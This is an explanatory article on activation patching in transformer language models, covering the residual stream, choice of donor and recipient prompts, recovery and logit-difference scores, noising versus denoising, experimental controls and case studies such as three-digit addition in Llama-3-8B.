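# Locating an answer inside a transformer: the prediction position, attention layers and copying

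## What a transformer computes at each token, and what patching measures

Activation patching is a method for finding which internal parts of a neural network determine a particular output. A researcher runs the network on one input, saves some of the numbers it computes, and inserts them into a run on a second input. If the output changes, it depends on something the inserted numbers carry. Researchers use the method mostly on transformers, the network design behind today's large language models, and often to study a single prediction of the next piece of text after a prompt.

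Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate patching with two prompts that differ in one name. A capable model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome" and "The Louvre is in" with "Paris". Suppose a researcher runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves the vector (the list of numbers) that the last layer produces at the final word, "in". The researcher then runs the Colosseum prompt and replaces the vector at the same layer and word with the saved one. The model now answers "Paris", although the prompt still names the Colosseum.

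That result is predictable without an experiment, because the model computes its answer from that one vector alone. Swaps lower in the model, at the same word in a middle layer or at a different word, are informative because their outcome depends on what the model has learned to do.

### Tokens, positions and the residual stream

A language model receives its prompt as a sequence of tokens in numbered positions. A short, common word is usually one token, while a long or rare word is usually several. The model uses the tokens at positions 1 to n to compute the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, at position n+1.

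The computation runs through a stack of layers. GPT-2, a family of models that OpenAI released in 2019 and that much of the early research used, has 12 layers in its "small" version and 48 in its largest. At every position the model keeps one vector, the residual stream, and each layer adds to it. The stream starts as the embedding of the token, a vector that the model has learned for that vocabulary item (GPT-2 also adds a vector for the position number). Each layer then contributes two terms, one from its attention sublayer and one from its MLP, or multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network. Variengien and Winsor (2023), in *Look Before You Leap*, write the update at each position as

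z(l) = z(l−1) + a(l) + m(l)

where z(l) is the residual stream after layer l, a(l) is the attention output and m(l) is the MLP output.

The two outputs depend on different things. The attention output at a position depends on z(l−1) at that position and at every earlier one. The MLP output depends on z(l−1) + a(l) at its own position alone. In the widespread "pre-norm" arrangement, each sublayer receives a rescaled (normalised) copy of the stream, as Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Weight Patching*, a preprint, set out:

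z′(l) = z(l−1) + Attention(Norm(z(l−1)))

z(l) = z′(l) + MLP(Norm(z′(l)))

The Pythia and Falcon models instead compute both sublayers from z(l−1), so a layer's MLP does not receive that layer's attention output. The sum keeps its form, but a researcher checking whether an MLP has processed the attention output has to look one layer later.

Each layer only adds to the vector at a position, so the final vector is the embedding plus all the attention and MLP outputs at that position. A researcher can therefore replace either the whole vector at some depth, including everything accumulated up to that point, or a single term of the sum, leaving the others unchanged.

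Attention is the only sublayer that moves information between positions. Both landmark prompts end in the same token, "in", so if they have the same number of tokens, the residual stream at that last position starts out identical in the two runs. By the last layer, the two vectors produce different answers. An MLP at "in" has no access to the word "Louvre" several tokens back, so attention must have moved the difference there, either directly or through a position in between, such as "is". Attention may have moved the finished answer, "Paris", or only the identity of the landmark, which an MLP at "in" then turned into a city.

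### Attention heads

An attention sublayer consists of several heads that work in parallel. GPT-2 small has 12 in each layer, 144 in all. For a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and each earlier one. The weights are never negative and add up to one. The head also computes a vector from each of these positions, takes the weighted sum of the vectors, multiplies it by its own output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream. The attention output a(l) is the sum of the heads' contributions (plus a constant vector in some models), so one head's contribution can be replaced without changing those of the other heads in the same layer.

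An attention head's QK weights determine where it attends, and a separate set of learned weights, OV, determines what it writes from there. A head that attends strongly to "Louvre" may therefore add nothing to the residual stream that favours "Paris".

### From the last vector to an answer

After the last layer, the model normalises the resulting vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives each token in the vocabulary a score called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. A token with a higher logit is more probable, and the difference between two tokens' logits determines the ratio of their probabilities.

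The model does this at every position at once, but only the logits at the last token of the prompt, called the prediction position, concern the text that comes next. The final-layer vectors at other positions don't affect the answer. Information computed at those positions in earlier layers affects it only if attention in one or more layers carries that information to the prediction position.

These facts let us predict the results of a few swaps without running them. Before the first layer, swapping the vector at "in" between the two landmark prompts changes nothing, because the two vectors are equal. Swapping the vectors at the landmark's name changes the answer completely, because the prompts differ nowhere else. After the last layer, swapping the vector at "in" changes the answer completely, and swapping the vectors at the name has no effect. The information that determines whether the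 answer is Rome or Paris must therefore pass from the name to "in" somewhere between these two points. The architecture does not determine at which layer this happens or whether the information arrives all at once, so researchers have to run swaps to find out.

### Activation patching as three runs

The procedure that Heimersheim and Nanda describe comes down to three passes through the same model, with its weights unchanged.

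1. The donor run. The model processes the donor prompt, "The Louvre is in", and the researcher saves the activations of interest.
2. The recipient run. The model processes the recipient prompt, "The Colosseum is in", without any interference. This gives the answer against which to compare.
3. The patched recipient run. The model processes the recipient prompt again, but at one chosen place the researcher overwrites the activation with its saved value from the donor run. The model computes everything after that place as usual.

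Other papers use other words for the two prompts: source and destination, source and target, or clean and corrupted.

In the third run, the researcher looks at the logits for "Paris" and "Rome", which usually fall between their values in the two unpatched runs. A common score, recovery, measures how far they have moved as a fraction of the whole distance between those values. Each patched run tests one layer at one position, so mapping 12 layers and five tokens takes 60 patched runs for a single pair of prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting with the whole residual stream, then patching smaller units, such as single heads, once the coarse map shows where to look.

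A patch at the prediction position can affect only the later layers at that position, because attention in these models reads only from the current and earlier positions, and no token follows the last one. The earlier positions keep their recipient values, and attention sublayers above the patch still read from them. These sublayers can bring the Colosseum back into a stream that now contains the Louvre. If later layers still retrieve information this way, a swap in a middle layer can fail to change the answer even though the donor's vector already held the right information.

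### What a causal effect means here

The effect of a patch is the difference in output between the patched run and the unpatched recipient run. The two runs differ only in the replaced activation, so that activation must account for the whole change. Researchers can make this comparison because they can run a network on the same prompt with and without the patch, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug.

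Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues made this connection explicit in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020). Mediation analysis comes from statistics and separates the effect that runs through an intermediate variable, called a mediator, from the rest of the effect. In the textbook example, a drug acts on a disease directly but also causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin also affects the disease, so it is a mediator. Vig and colleagues studied gender bias, mainly in GPT-2, by treating neurons and attention heads as mediators between a prompt and a prediction.

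Their worked example starts from the prompt "The nurse said that". The model gave "he" a probability of about 3.1% and "she" about 22.4%, a ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the probabilities were 31.5% and 2.4%, a ratio of 13.1. The total effect is the relative change in the ratio, 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6. To find the part that passes through one component, which they called the indirect effect, they left the text at "nurse" and set the component to the value it takes when the text has "man". This operation is activation patching, with "The man said that" as donor and "The nurse said that" as recipient. For the direct effect, they changed the text to "man" and held the component at its "nurse" value.

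A few components accounted for much of the effect. In a 2020 study of GPT-2 small, a model with 117 million parameters, intervening on 10 of the 144 heads matched the effect of intervening on all of them, on sentences in which a pronoun could refer to either of two people. The head experiments replaced the attention weights, which determine how strongly a head attends to each position. This is a narrower change than replacing a head's entire output.

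A causal effect in this sense is specific to a pair of prompts, and an activation may have a large effect for one pair and none for another. The two landmark prompts share the same language, sentence form and type of question, so swapping activations between them cannot reveal the parts of the model that handle those things, however much the answer depends on them. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt would instead locate where the model represents the language of the text.

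A large effect also doesn't show that the patched component produced the information. A vector in layer 20 already reflects everything that the layers below computed from the donor prompt. This is Sun and colleagues' main objection to activation-based localisation. A component can look decisive because it collects or amplifies an upstream signal, even though the weights that create the signal are elsewhere. They instead swap weights between two versions of a model. Patching activations is still the direct test of where an answer takes effect during a run, but it gives only part of the evidence about which weights store the underlying fact or skill.

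### Information that a probe can decode and information that the model uses

An older way to examine a model's internals is to train a probe, a small classifier that uses saved activations to predict some property of the input, such as whether a noun is plural. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the property is decodable from the activations. But the probe is trained separately from the model, so its success shows that the activations correlate with the property, not whether the model uses it.

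*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a tiny network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. Of its three internal units, the first holds x + y, the second holds x + y + z, and the third holds z. The output copies the second unit and ignores the other two. For the input 1, 2, 3, the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first unit recovers x + y without error.

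With 4, 5, 6 as the donor input, the first unit holds 9. If we copy that 9 into the first unit during the run on 1, 2, 3, the output is still 6. A network that first added x and y, then added z to the result, would have output 9 + 3 = 12. The probe would have been equally successful on both networks, but the swap distinguishes them.

Trained models show the same gap. The 2021 paper also examined a version of BERT, Google's 2018 transformer, trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Probes could decode the logical relation between two noun phrases at nearly every location tested, but swaps showed that the model used that relation at only a few of them.

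Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020), in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment*, had earlier found similar breadth with probes, which could decode a relation between two words at 34 of the 36 locations tested. They had less evidence from swaps. The full set of about 7 million swaps took so much computation that they ran it at only one location, chosen after they tried a random sample of swaps at all 36. There the model behaved as they had hypothesized on several groups of examples, the largest containing 98 of the dataset's 2,678 examples. It is unclear whether the other 35 locations mattered.

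Huang and Chang (2025), in the preprint *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a 12-layer vision transformer to count objects. The model reads its answer from one special token, as a language model reads its prediction from the last token. From the middle layers on, a probe could read the correct count from that token more than 90% of the time, but swapping the token between two images changed the model's answer only in the final layers. They tentatively suggest that attention was still writing new signals into the token in the middle layers, so the effect of a swap there did not last.

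They also found the opposite mismatch in the middle layers, where swapping the tokens that covered the objects changed the answer, although probes could extract little about the count from those tokens. The images were simple black shapes on a grid, and the researchers tested 20 pairs, so the exact layers mean little for language models. But the example shows that the two measurements can disagree in both directions within one network.

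*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026), a small preprint study, offers some evidence from a language model too. It used a probe that predicts true or false from the activation at the last token of a prompt in Google's Gemma-2-9B. The study split the activation into many directions, or features, and removed some of them, whereas patching would substitute a donor's values. Removing features that the probe relied on and that the model's answer was also sensitive to flipped 13% to 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that mattered mainly to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. Over five repetitions on resampled data, the gap between the first two groups narrowed, with about 10.5% and 5.9% of answers flipped. The order held each time, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

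Even if a probe can read "Paris" from a middle layer's vector at "in", the prediction position, the answer may not be settled there. If swapping that vector changes the answer, something in it controls the answer. The swap alone doesn't show whether the vector holds the answer itself, the name of the landmark, or an instruction about where to look.

### One procedure, several names

The procedure has several names because researchers arrived at it with different questions. Vig and colleagues wanted to know how much of an effect passes through a given component, and borrowed the vocabulary of mediation. Geiger, Richardson and Potts wanted to know whether a network carries out a particular algorithm. They picked a variable in the algorithm and checked whether exchanging a vector in the network had the same effect as exchanging that variable's value in the algorithm. They called the exchange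 an interchange intervention. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which develops the formal theory, credits the term to their 2020 paper and the 2021 one.

Variengien and Winsor use "activation patching" and the simplest form of "interchange intervention" to mean the same thing. Heimersheim and Nanda do too, and they list "resample ablation" and "causal tracing" as other names for it. Resample ablation usually means inserting activations from an altered prompt into a run that would otherwise give the right answer, to see what stops working. Some researchers use "causal tracing" for any patch that restores a correct answer, while others use it for a specific method of locating factual recall that adds random noise to the prompt's embeddings instead of using a second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend avoiding the term.

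## Choosing the two prompts, the score and the controls

Because a patch can reveal only what differs between the two prompts, the choice of prompts decides what an experiment can find.

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses multiple-choice questions, which make the effect of this choice easy to see. One prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what color corn is, and lists four lettered options. The model has to answer with the letter in front of "yellow". If yellow is option A in the recipient, there are two ways to write a donor with a different correct answer.

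| Recipient | Donor 1: the answer moves | Donor 2: the letters change |
|---|---|---|
| A. yellow | A. grey | Q. yellow |
| B. grey | B. yellow | Z. grey |
| C. blue | C. blue | R. blue |
| D. pink | D. pink | X. pink |
| Correct: A | Correct: B | Correct: Q |

Suppose the vector at the prediction position in some layer holds only the location of the right option (first, second, third or fourth). Swapping in that vector from donor 1 changes "first" to "second", and the later layers turn this into the letter B. Swapping it in from donor 2 has no effect, because yellow is first in both lists. Donor 2's vector can change the answer to Q only if it already holds the letter. In one model, Olmo 0724 7B Instruct, layer 24 stood out when the donor prompt moved the answer, and layer 29 when it changed the symbols. Wiegreffe and colleagues tentatively explain the difference the same way.

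Moving an option complicates swaps at earlier positions. A researcher who patches the end of the recipient's yellow option can take the vector from the donor's yellow option or from the donor's option A. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026), a preprint, treats these as separate experiments, content-aligned and symbol-aligned patching. This problem doesn't arise at the prediction position, because each prompt has only one last token.

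The choice of prompts also matters in indirect object identification, a much-studied task in which a model completes "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" with "Mary". Heimersheim and Nanda list several ways to alter the prompt. If the second sentence begins with "Mary" instead, the answer becomes "John", so both the name and its position in the first sentence change. If the names in the first sentence are also swapped, the answer is still "John" but comes second, as "Mary" did in the original, so a patch can trace only the name, not its position.

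The choice of prompts affects which components a search finds. In 2022, Wang and colleagues identified three "name mover" heads in GPT-2 small, which attend to the correct name and copy it at the prediction position. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) mostly missed these heads when they altered the repeated name, but found all three with almost every variant of activation patching when they altered the two names in the opening clause. Heimersheim and Nanda advise using narrow changes to explore a model and a wide range of prompts to confirm an explanation.

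### Recovery, probability and flip rate

As a formula, the recovery score is

recovery = (patched − recipient) / (donor − recipient)

Each term is a logit difference from one of the three runs: the logit of the donor's answer minus the logit of the recipient's answer. Suppose the difference is +4 in the donor run, −3 in the recipient run and +2.6 in the patched run. Then

recovery = (2.6 − (−3)) / (4 − (−3)) = 5.6 / 7 = 0.8

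A recovery of 0.8 means the patch has moved the model 80% of the way from the recipient's result to the donor's. Recovery exceeds 1 if the patched run favours the donor's answer more strongly than the donor run does, and it falls below 0 if the patch strengthens the recipient's answer.

Other scores can rank the same results differently. The table converts five logit differences to probabilities, assuming that the probabilities of the two answers sum to 1.

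| Logit difference | Recovery | Probability of the donor's answer | Winning answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (recipient) | 0 | 4.7% | recipient's |
| −0.1 | 0.41 | 47.5% | recipient's |
| +0.1 | 0.44 | 52.5% | donor's |
| +2.6 | 0.80 | 93.1% | donor's |
| +4 (donor) | 1 | 98.2% | donor's |

Patches that produce logit differences of −0.1 and +0.1 are nearly equal in strength, but if they did so on every pair of prompts, the flip rate (the share of pairs where the donor's answer wins) would be 0% for the first and 100% for the second. Probability changes more smoothly, though still unevenly. At a logit difference of +2.6, the probability has covered about 95% of the distance between the two unpatched runs, while the logit difference has covered 80%. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it starts.

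For this reason they prefer the logit difference for exploration, when many components may each contribute a little. They consider accuracy a reasonable score for confirming a finished explanation. The 2025 preprint *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* still uses a flip rate, counting the questions on which copying one layer's output between two personas gives the correct token the highest logit. Wiegreffe and colleagues report both logits and probabilities, because probabilities also show how an answer letter compares with the rest of the vocabulary.

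The logit difference can also mislead. If a patch damages the model so badly that every token gets the same logit, the difference is 0, which counts as a recovery of 3/7, or 0.43, on the scale above, even though the donor contributed nothing useful. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend looking at the two answers' scores separately, to see whether the patch raised the score of the donor's answer or only lowered that of the recipient's.

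Probability can miss components that lower the score of the correct answer. GPT-2 small has two such heads for the task with John and Mary. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, the original answer had an average probability of 0.03 in the recipient run, so no patch could lower that average by more than 0.03. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean, which here meant −0.027 or lower. One of the two heads scored −0.022, so probability missed it, but the logit difference detected both. When they replaced all the names with unrelated ones, the starting probability fell to 0.0005 and probability missed both heads.

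Some models give too few correct answers for any of these scores to be useful. In the preprint *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with several parallel residual streams, and only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts passed their check that the model could answer correctly. They instead used KL divergence, which measures how far one whole probability distribution is from another. A large KL divergence shows that a patch changed the prediction, but the change may have little to do with the answer of interest.

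### Replacing tokens or adding noise

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced a method for locating factual recall. It adds noise to only the embeddings of the prompt's subject, such as "The Eiffel Tower", and then patches in activations from the run without noise. This works for any sentence, whereas replacing the subject requires another subject of a similar kind with the same number of tokens.

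Zhang and Nanda tested whether adding noise and replacing tokens lead to the same conclusions. For factual recall, they used GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of prompts, and restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at the last token of the subject. The effect had a clear peak around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was barely noticeable with replaced tokens. Over a range of window sizes, the peaks with noise were two to five times as high as those with replaced tokens.

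Restoring several layers together also raised the peaks, typically to at least 20% above the sum of the layers' separate effects. However, on some arithmetic tasks in another model, GPT-J, replacing tokens could instead give the more concentrated result.

To look for a cause, they examined the name mover heads on 500 sentences. In undisturbed runs, these heads put an average of 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Replacing the repeated name kept this pattern but swapped the two people's roles. Adding noise to the repeated name split the heads' attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring a group of earlier heads that direct the name movers then gave a recovery of 1.04 with replaced tokens but only 0.49 with noise.

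Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that did not occur in training, which stops the mechanism under study from working normally. They call their evidence for this tentative. If they are right, restoring an activation that carries the right information may still fail under noise, because the noise may also disrupt the components that use it.

They also found that changing only the score can change how important a position looks. When they patched MLP outputs at every token of the factual prompts, using replaced tokens, the last subject token had 4.33 times the total effect of the middle subject tokens measured by probability, but only 1.22 times measured by logit difference.

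They recommend measuring the logit difference and corrupting the prompt by replacing tokens, using noise only when no suitable replacement exists. They tested models of up to 6 billion parameters and only restored activations in a corrupted run, so the comparison doesn't cover patching corrupted activations into a clean run.

Later benchmarks adopted much of this. In *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing interpretability methods, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues assign a fixed donor prompt to every recipient prompt and cite Zhang and Nanda for their choice of the logit difference. They fix the pairs because the donor largely defines the task. If the donor contains a random new name, the experiment measures how the model ranks the right name above a random one, rather than above the other name in the sentence. The competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025)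 used the same fixed pairs.

Researchers differ more in the scores they use than in how they choose prompts. Peng and colleagues replace tokens and measure KL divergence. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026), another preprint, patches between sentences with different subjects and reports a "restoration score".

### Restoring a broken run and breaking an intact one

In many experiments, only one of the two runs shows the behaviour under study. Researchers usually call this run clean and the other corrupted. Denoising copies an activation from the clean run into the corrupted one to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the answer. Noising copies in the opposite direction to test whether the answer depends on the clean activation. The term applies even when no random noise is involved.

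Heimersheim and Nanda use two small circuits to show that these tests can find different components. In both circuits, components A and B feed into C, and only C feeds the output. All three are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. C needs both inputs in the first circuit but only one in the second.

| Circuit | Restore A in the corrupted run | Break A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C = A AND B | 1 AND 0 = 0: no effect | 0 AND 1 = 0: the answer is lost |
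| C = A OR B | 1 OR 0 = 1: the answer returns | 0 OR 1 = 1: no effect |

The same holds for B. A researcher who only restores activations will miss A and B in the AND circuit, and one who only breaks them will miss both in the OR circuit. Both methods find C in both circuits.

Heimersheim and Nanda invent an example of the AND case, in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron combines the two words and raises the logit of "Prize". If the corrupted prompt consists of random words, breaking any of these parts in the clean run removes the answer. In the corrupted run, restoring the head alone does not bring the answer back, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring the neuron is enough, since its clean value already reflects both words.

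Redundant attention heads resemble the OR case. In GPT-2 small, when researchers disable a name mover head, a backup head becomes active and replaces part of the lost effect, so the name mover looks less important than it is. In a study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backup made up for about 70% of the lost effect, so the experimenter saw only the remaining 30%.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, use this difference to sort the connections between components. They run both noising and denoising, then label connections found only by noising as AND, those found only by denoising as OR, and those found by both as additive.

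To check the labels in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two connections leading into the same component. Removing one OR connection had little effect, while removing one AND connection did about as much damage as removing two. For additive connections, removing a second one added substantially to the damage. Almost all the OR connections came from components with the same function, as one would expect of backups.

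The labels depend on how many connections are kept in each direction. If noising keeps far more than denoising, some additive connections end up in the AND group, so Chen and colleagues match the two numbers. They also conclude from their analysis that a fast gradient-based approximation to patching finds none of the OR connections when run only in the noising direction.

The model can answer both landmark prompts from the introduction, so neither is corrupted. A swap between them removes one answer and supplies another at once. The experiment is still worth running in both directions because the results can differ.

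In the preprint *Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering*, You, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied models that could answer a question themselves or give up points to consult an expert. They swapped activations between prompts that contained the same question but differed in the penalty for consulting or its wording. In 18 of 36 comparisons, the swaps in both directions produced the predicted shift in the model's preference, and the shift was statistically significant. In the other 18, at least one direction did not meet this standard.

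### Controls

A high recovery on its own doesn't show that the patch transferred the intended information. Several controls can rule out other explanations.

The model should answer both prompts correctly, and the two answers should differ, as Wiegreffe and colleagues require. Otherwise the donor may contribute only a wrong guess, and if the two unpatched logit differences are close together, dividing by the gap can turn a trivial change into a very large recovery score. This check can exclude whole models. Mueller and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the right name in 92% of their sentences with an indirect object but answered only 6% of their simple multiple-choice questions correctly. The check also limits the conclusion to prompts that the model can answer correctly.

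The two prompts should have the same number of tokens, with the changed words in the same places. If "Colosseum" takes more tokens than "Louvre", the words after it sit at later positions, so swapping the vectors at one position changes the word as well as the landmark. Matching the last tokens by hand partly solves this, but their vectors may still differ because the prompts have different lengths. Mueller and colleagues used only names that form a single token in every model they tested.

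You and colleagues add two checks on the patch itself. They replace an activation with its own value, which should leave the output unchanged and so exposes errors in the procedure. They also disturb the run with a random vector of equal norm, meaning equal length, and subtract the effect of this disturbance from that of the patch:

adjusted effect = (patched − unpatched) − (randomly disturbed − unpatched)

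In the worked example, the patch raised the logit difference by 5.6. If a random vector of the same size raised it by 2, subtracting that would leave 3.6, and recovery would drop from 0.8 to about 0.51. The subtraction removes the part of the effect that any disturbance of that size would produce.

But a random vector is unlike anything the model normally computes, so it may do more or less damage than a real activation. An unrelated donor avoids this problem. For the landmark prompts, a researcher could copy the last token's vector at the same layer from a sentence about cooking. This may well lower the score of "Rome", but it should not raise "Paris" as the Louvre donor does. If both donors produce the same recovery, the patch has probably only erased the recipient's answer.

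Finally, the researcher should test the chosen layer and position on prompts that were not used to choose them. A sweep over 12 layers and five tokens gives 60 results, and the largest is probably partly due to chance. You and colleagues chose their layers on 128 questions and tested them on 512 questions from another dataset, partly with new wording and costs. Mueller and colleagues' private test set for the indirect-object task uses names and objects that do not occur in the public data, so a method cannot succeed by fitting particular words.

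All these controls assume that the donor is a single prompt. Researchers sometimes insert an average over many prompts instead, which cancels details that the prompts don't share. But the average of real activations may be a vector that the model never produces. The average of two perpendicular vectors of length 1 has length 0.71, and the average of a hundred mutually perpendicular ones has length 0.1. In a pre-norm model, later sublayers normalise their input and add outputs of roughly the usual size, so a shortened residual stream has less influence on the final sum than a normal one.

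Rescaling the average corrects its length but not its direction, and the midpoint between the vectors for two cities may not represent any city. According to Mueller and colleagues, real donor prompts have an advantage over noise and constants because they give each component only values that some input would actually produce. Heimersheim and Nanda prefer a real second prompt to an average, though they rate averages slightly above zeros. Reporting results from individual donors alongside the averaged result would show whether the effect also occurs with activations that the model really computes.

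## Finding the position: when one token carries the whole effect

The architecture fixes the result of patching the prediction position at either end of the model. After the last layer, recovery is 1 for any model and task. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) mention this in passing about their own experiments in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. At the embeddings, recovery is 0 if both prompts end in the same token at the same position.

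A claim that one position carries the whole effect is informative about a particular model only if it specifies the layer. What the model has learned determines the depth at which recovery at the prediction position rises (the transition layer), how many layers the rise takes, and whether the earlier positions lose their effect at the same depth.

### Reading recovery layer by layer

To find the transition layer, a researcher patches the residual stream at the prediction position after each layer in turn, then repeats the sweep with all the earlier positions patched together. A 12-layer model might give these invented values, where layer 0 means the embeddings:

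| Patch after layer | 0 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction position only | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.97 | 1 |
| All earlier positions | 1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0 |

The transition layer here is layer 8. Recovery of 0.86 after this layer means that the vector already holds most of what the model needs to produce the donor's answer. It also means that later layers do little to undo the swap, although they can still attend to the recipient's text at every earlier position. Low recovery is harder to interpret, because the information may not have arrived yet or later attention may overwrite it.

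The two rows are closely related. Patching all the earlier positions of the recipient with the donor's vectors leaves a mixed state, with the recipient's vector at the last position and the donor's everywhere else. Patching only the last position in the opposite direction, from recipient to donor, leaves exactly the same mixed state. The layers above the patch receive nothing else, so they must produce the same logits in both cases. With recovery measured by logit difference, it follows that

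recovery (earlier positions, donor into recipient) = 1 − recovery (last position, recipient into donor)

If patches at the last position work equally well in both directions, the two rows of the table must add up to 1 at every layer. A sum far from 1 means that the directions differ, or that the answer needs matching information from both the last position and the earlier ones. This relation holds only when the patch to the earlier positions covers all of them, because patching the landmark's name alone can fail where patching every earlier position succeeds.

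A flip rate makes the transition look sharper than recovery does, because it hides the smaller changes on either side. Averaging across pairs makes the transition look more gradual. If half the pairs switch completely at layer 6 and the other half at layer 10, the mean recovery is 0.5 in between, although no single pair has a gradual transition. Plotting pairs separately shows whether the individual transitions are gradual or sharp.

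### Three-digit addition in Llama-3-8B

In the preprint *Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3*, Yan (2026) reports a transition that takes a single layer. The model is the base version of Meta's Llama-3-8B, which has 32 layers. Each prompt has the form "Calculate: 123+456 = ", with a space at the end, and adds two numbers from 1 to 999 whose sum is from 200 to 999. Each of these sums is a single token, so the model gives its whole answer in one prediction. It is right about 99% of the time.

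Yan paired problems that the model solved correctly and that had different sums. In each pair, Yan copied the residual stream after one layer from the model's run on one problem (the donor) into its run on the other (the recipient), either at the last token alone or at all tokens except the last. A patch counted as a success only if the model then produced exactly the donor's sum.

| Patch after layer | Last token only | All other tokens |
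|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | 0.00 | about 0.99 |
| 17–32 | 1.00 | about 0.00 |

The 0.00 at layer 0 and the 1.00 at layer 32 follow from the architecture, since every prompt ends in the same space character. The empirical result is that the last token's vector never transfers the donor's sum when taken right after layer 16, but always does when taken right after layer 17.

Above the transition, the success rates for patching the other tokens add little, because if a patch at the last token succeeds whichever problem is the donor, the opposite patch must fail. Below the transition, they help interpret a failed patch at the last token. That failure could also mean that the mixed state produces nonsense, but the success rate of 0.99 for the other tokens shows that the model still computes the sum that the earlier tokens specify.

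In a second experiment, Yan removed attention from a chosen layer and every layer above it by setting the attention output to zero at every position, leaving the MLPs unchanged. On problems that the intact model had solved, removing attention from layers 17–32 reduced accuracy to about 0%, while removing it from layers 18–32 left accuracy at 99.9% or higher.

Swaps can't test whether later layers still need to read what the two prompts share, such as the word "Calculate" and the plus sign, but this experiment can. The second result shows that layers 18–32 don't, so the last token has everything it needs from other positions by the end of layer 17.

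Attention in layer 17 may not deliver all the information. Earlier layers may have supplied part of it, but the score would not reflect this because an answer with only some of the donor's digits counts as a failure. Removing attention from layer 17 alone might also do less damage than removing it from layers 17–32, since later attention layers could partly compensate, as backup heads do in GPT-2 small.

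The preprint's text is inconsistent by one layer, with Yan placing the boundary near layer 17 in the abstract and conclusion but at layer 16 in several other passages. In one passage, Yan writes that accuracy survives when the removal starts at layer 17, but in the table for that experiment it falls to about zero. Yan may have mixed two numbering schemes, because the main text counts layers up to 32 and the appendix up to 31. In the tables for both experiments, the change happens in layer 17.

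Yan also changed single digits of the answer, for example turning 423 into 453. To do this, Yan subtracted the average direction for the old digit from the last token's vector and added the direction for the new one. Directions learned when a neighbouring digit had one value usually failed when it had another, unless Yan first rotated them with a learned map.

The swaps don't show whether the vector after layer 17 contains the finished sum or the two numbers, which the MLPs in later layers would then have to add. The result comes from one model and one kind of problem, so the depth and sharpness of the boundary would have to be measured again for other tasks.

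The last token is also important in much smaller models. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) trained transformers from scratch on four-digit addition and on questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" They gave 5% of the training problems wrong answers to study how a model memorises them. For each position, they replaced the output of an attention or MLP sublayer with its value from another problem and measured how much the correct answer's logit fell. The last token of the prompt mattered most in both tasks, although MLPs in the early layers also played a key part in the questions about people. Replacing one sublayer's output does not guarantee full recovery, but we should still expect some concentration at the last token, because every effect has to pass through it to reach the logits.

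### A sanity check in a model for tables

A result that follows from the architecture can easily look like a discovery, as an experiment outside language shows. In *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that predicts a missing value in a table from example rows that include that value. In one task, each row contained three random numbers a, b and c, and the model had to predict a·b + c. They corrupted part of the input, then restored clean activations one position at a time.

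With a single test row, the sequence had 265 positions. Restoring the last one gave 100% recovery, while restoring any other position had a negligible effect. This last position belongs to the test row's unknown value, and the model produces its prediction there.

Gupta and colleagues rightly call this a sanity check. They replaced an activation inside an attention sublayer, so the architecture did not strictly guarantee the full 100%, but it did guarantee that any effect on the prediction had to pass through that position. An experiment that failed to find the effect there would probably contain an error, such as an off-by-one index. Finding it gives some assurance that the code works but reveals very little about how TabPFN multiplies two numbers.

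With 64 test rows, the sequence grew to 328 positions, and none of them gave a valid recovery at any layer. The largest effect was small and did not occur at the last position. Gupta and colleagues explain that the score now averages over 64 predictions, so no single position influences it enough. The sequence gains one position for each added test row, which suggests that each prediction has its own position. If so, a patch at one position could directly change only one of the 64 predictions, or about 1.6% of the average. The clean and corrupted averages were also close together, which makes recovery unstable.

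They conclude that the computation can't be localised by position under these conditions. The experiment doesn't support such a general conclusion, because nobody patched all 64 output positions together, which would be the counterpart of the first test.

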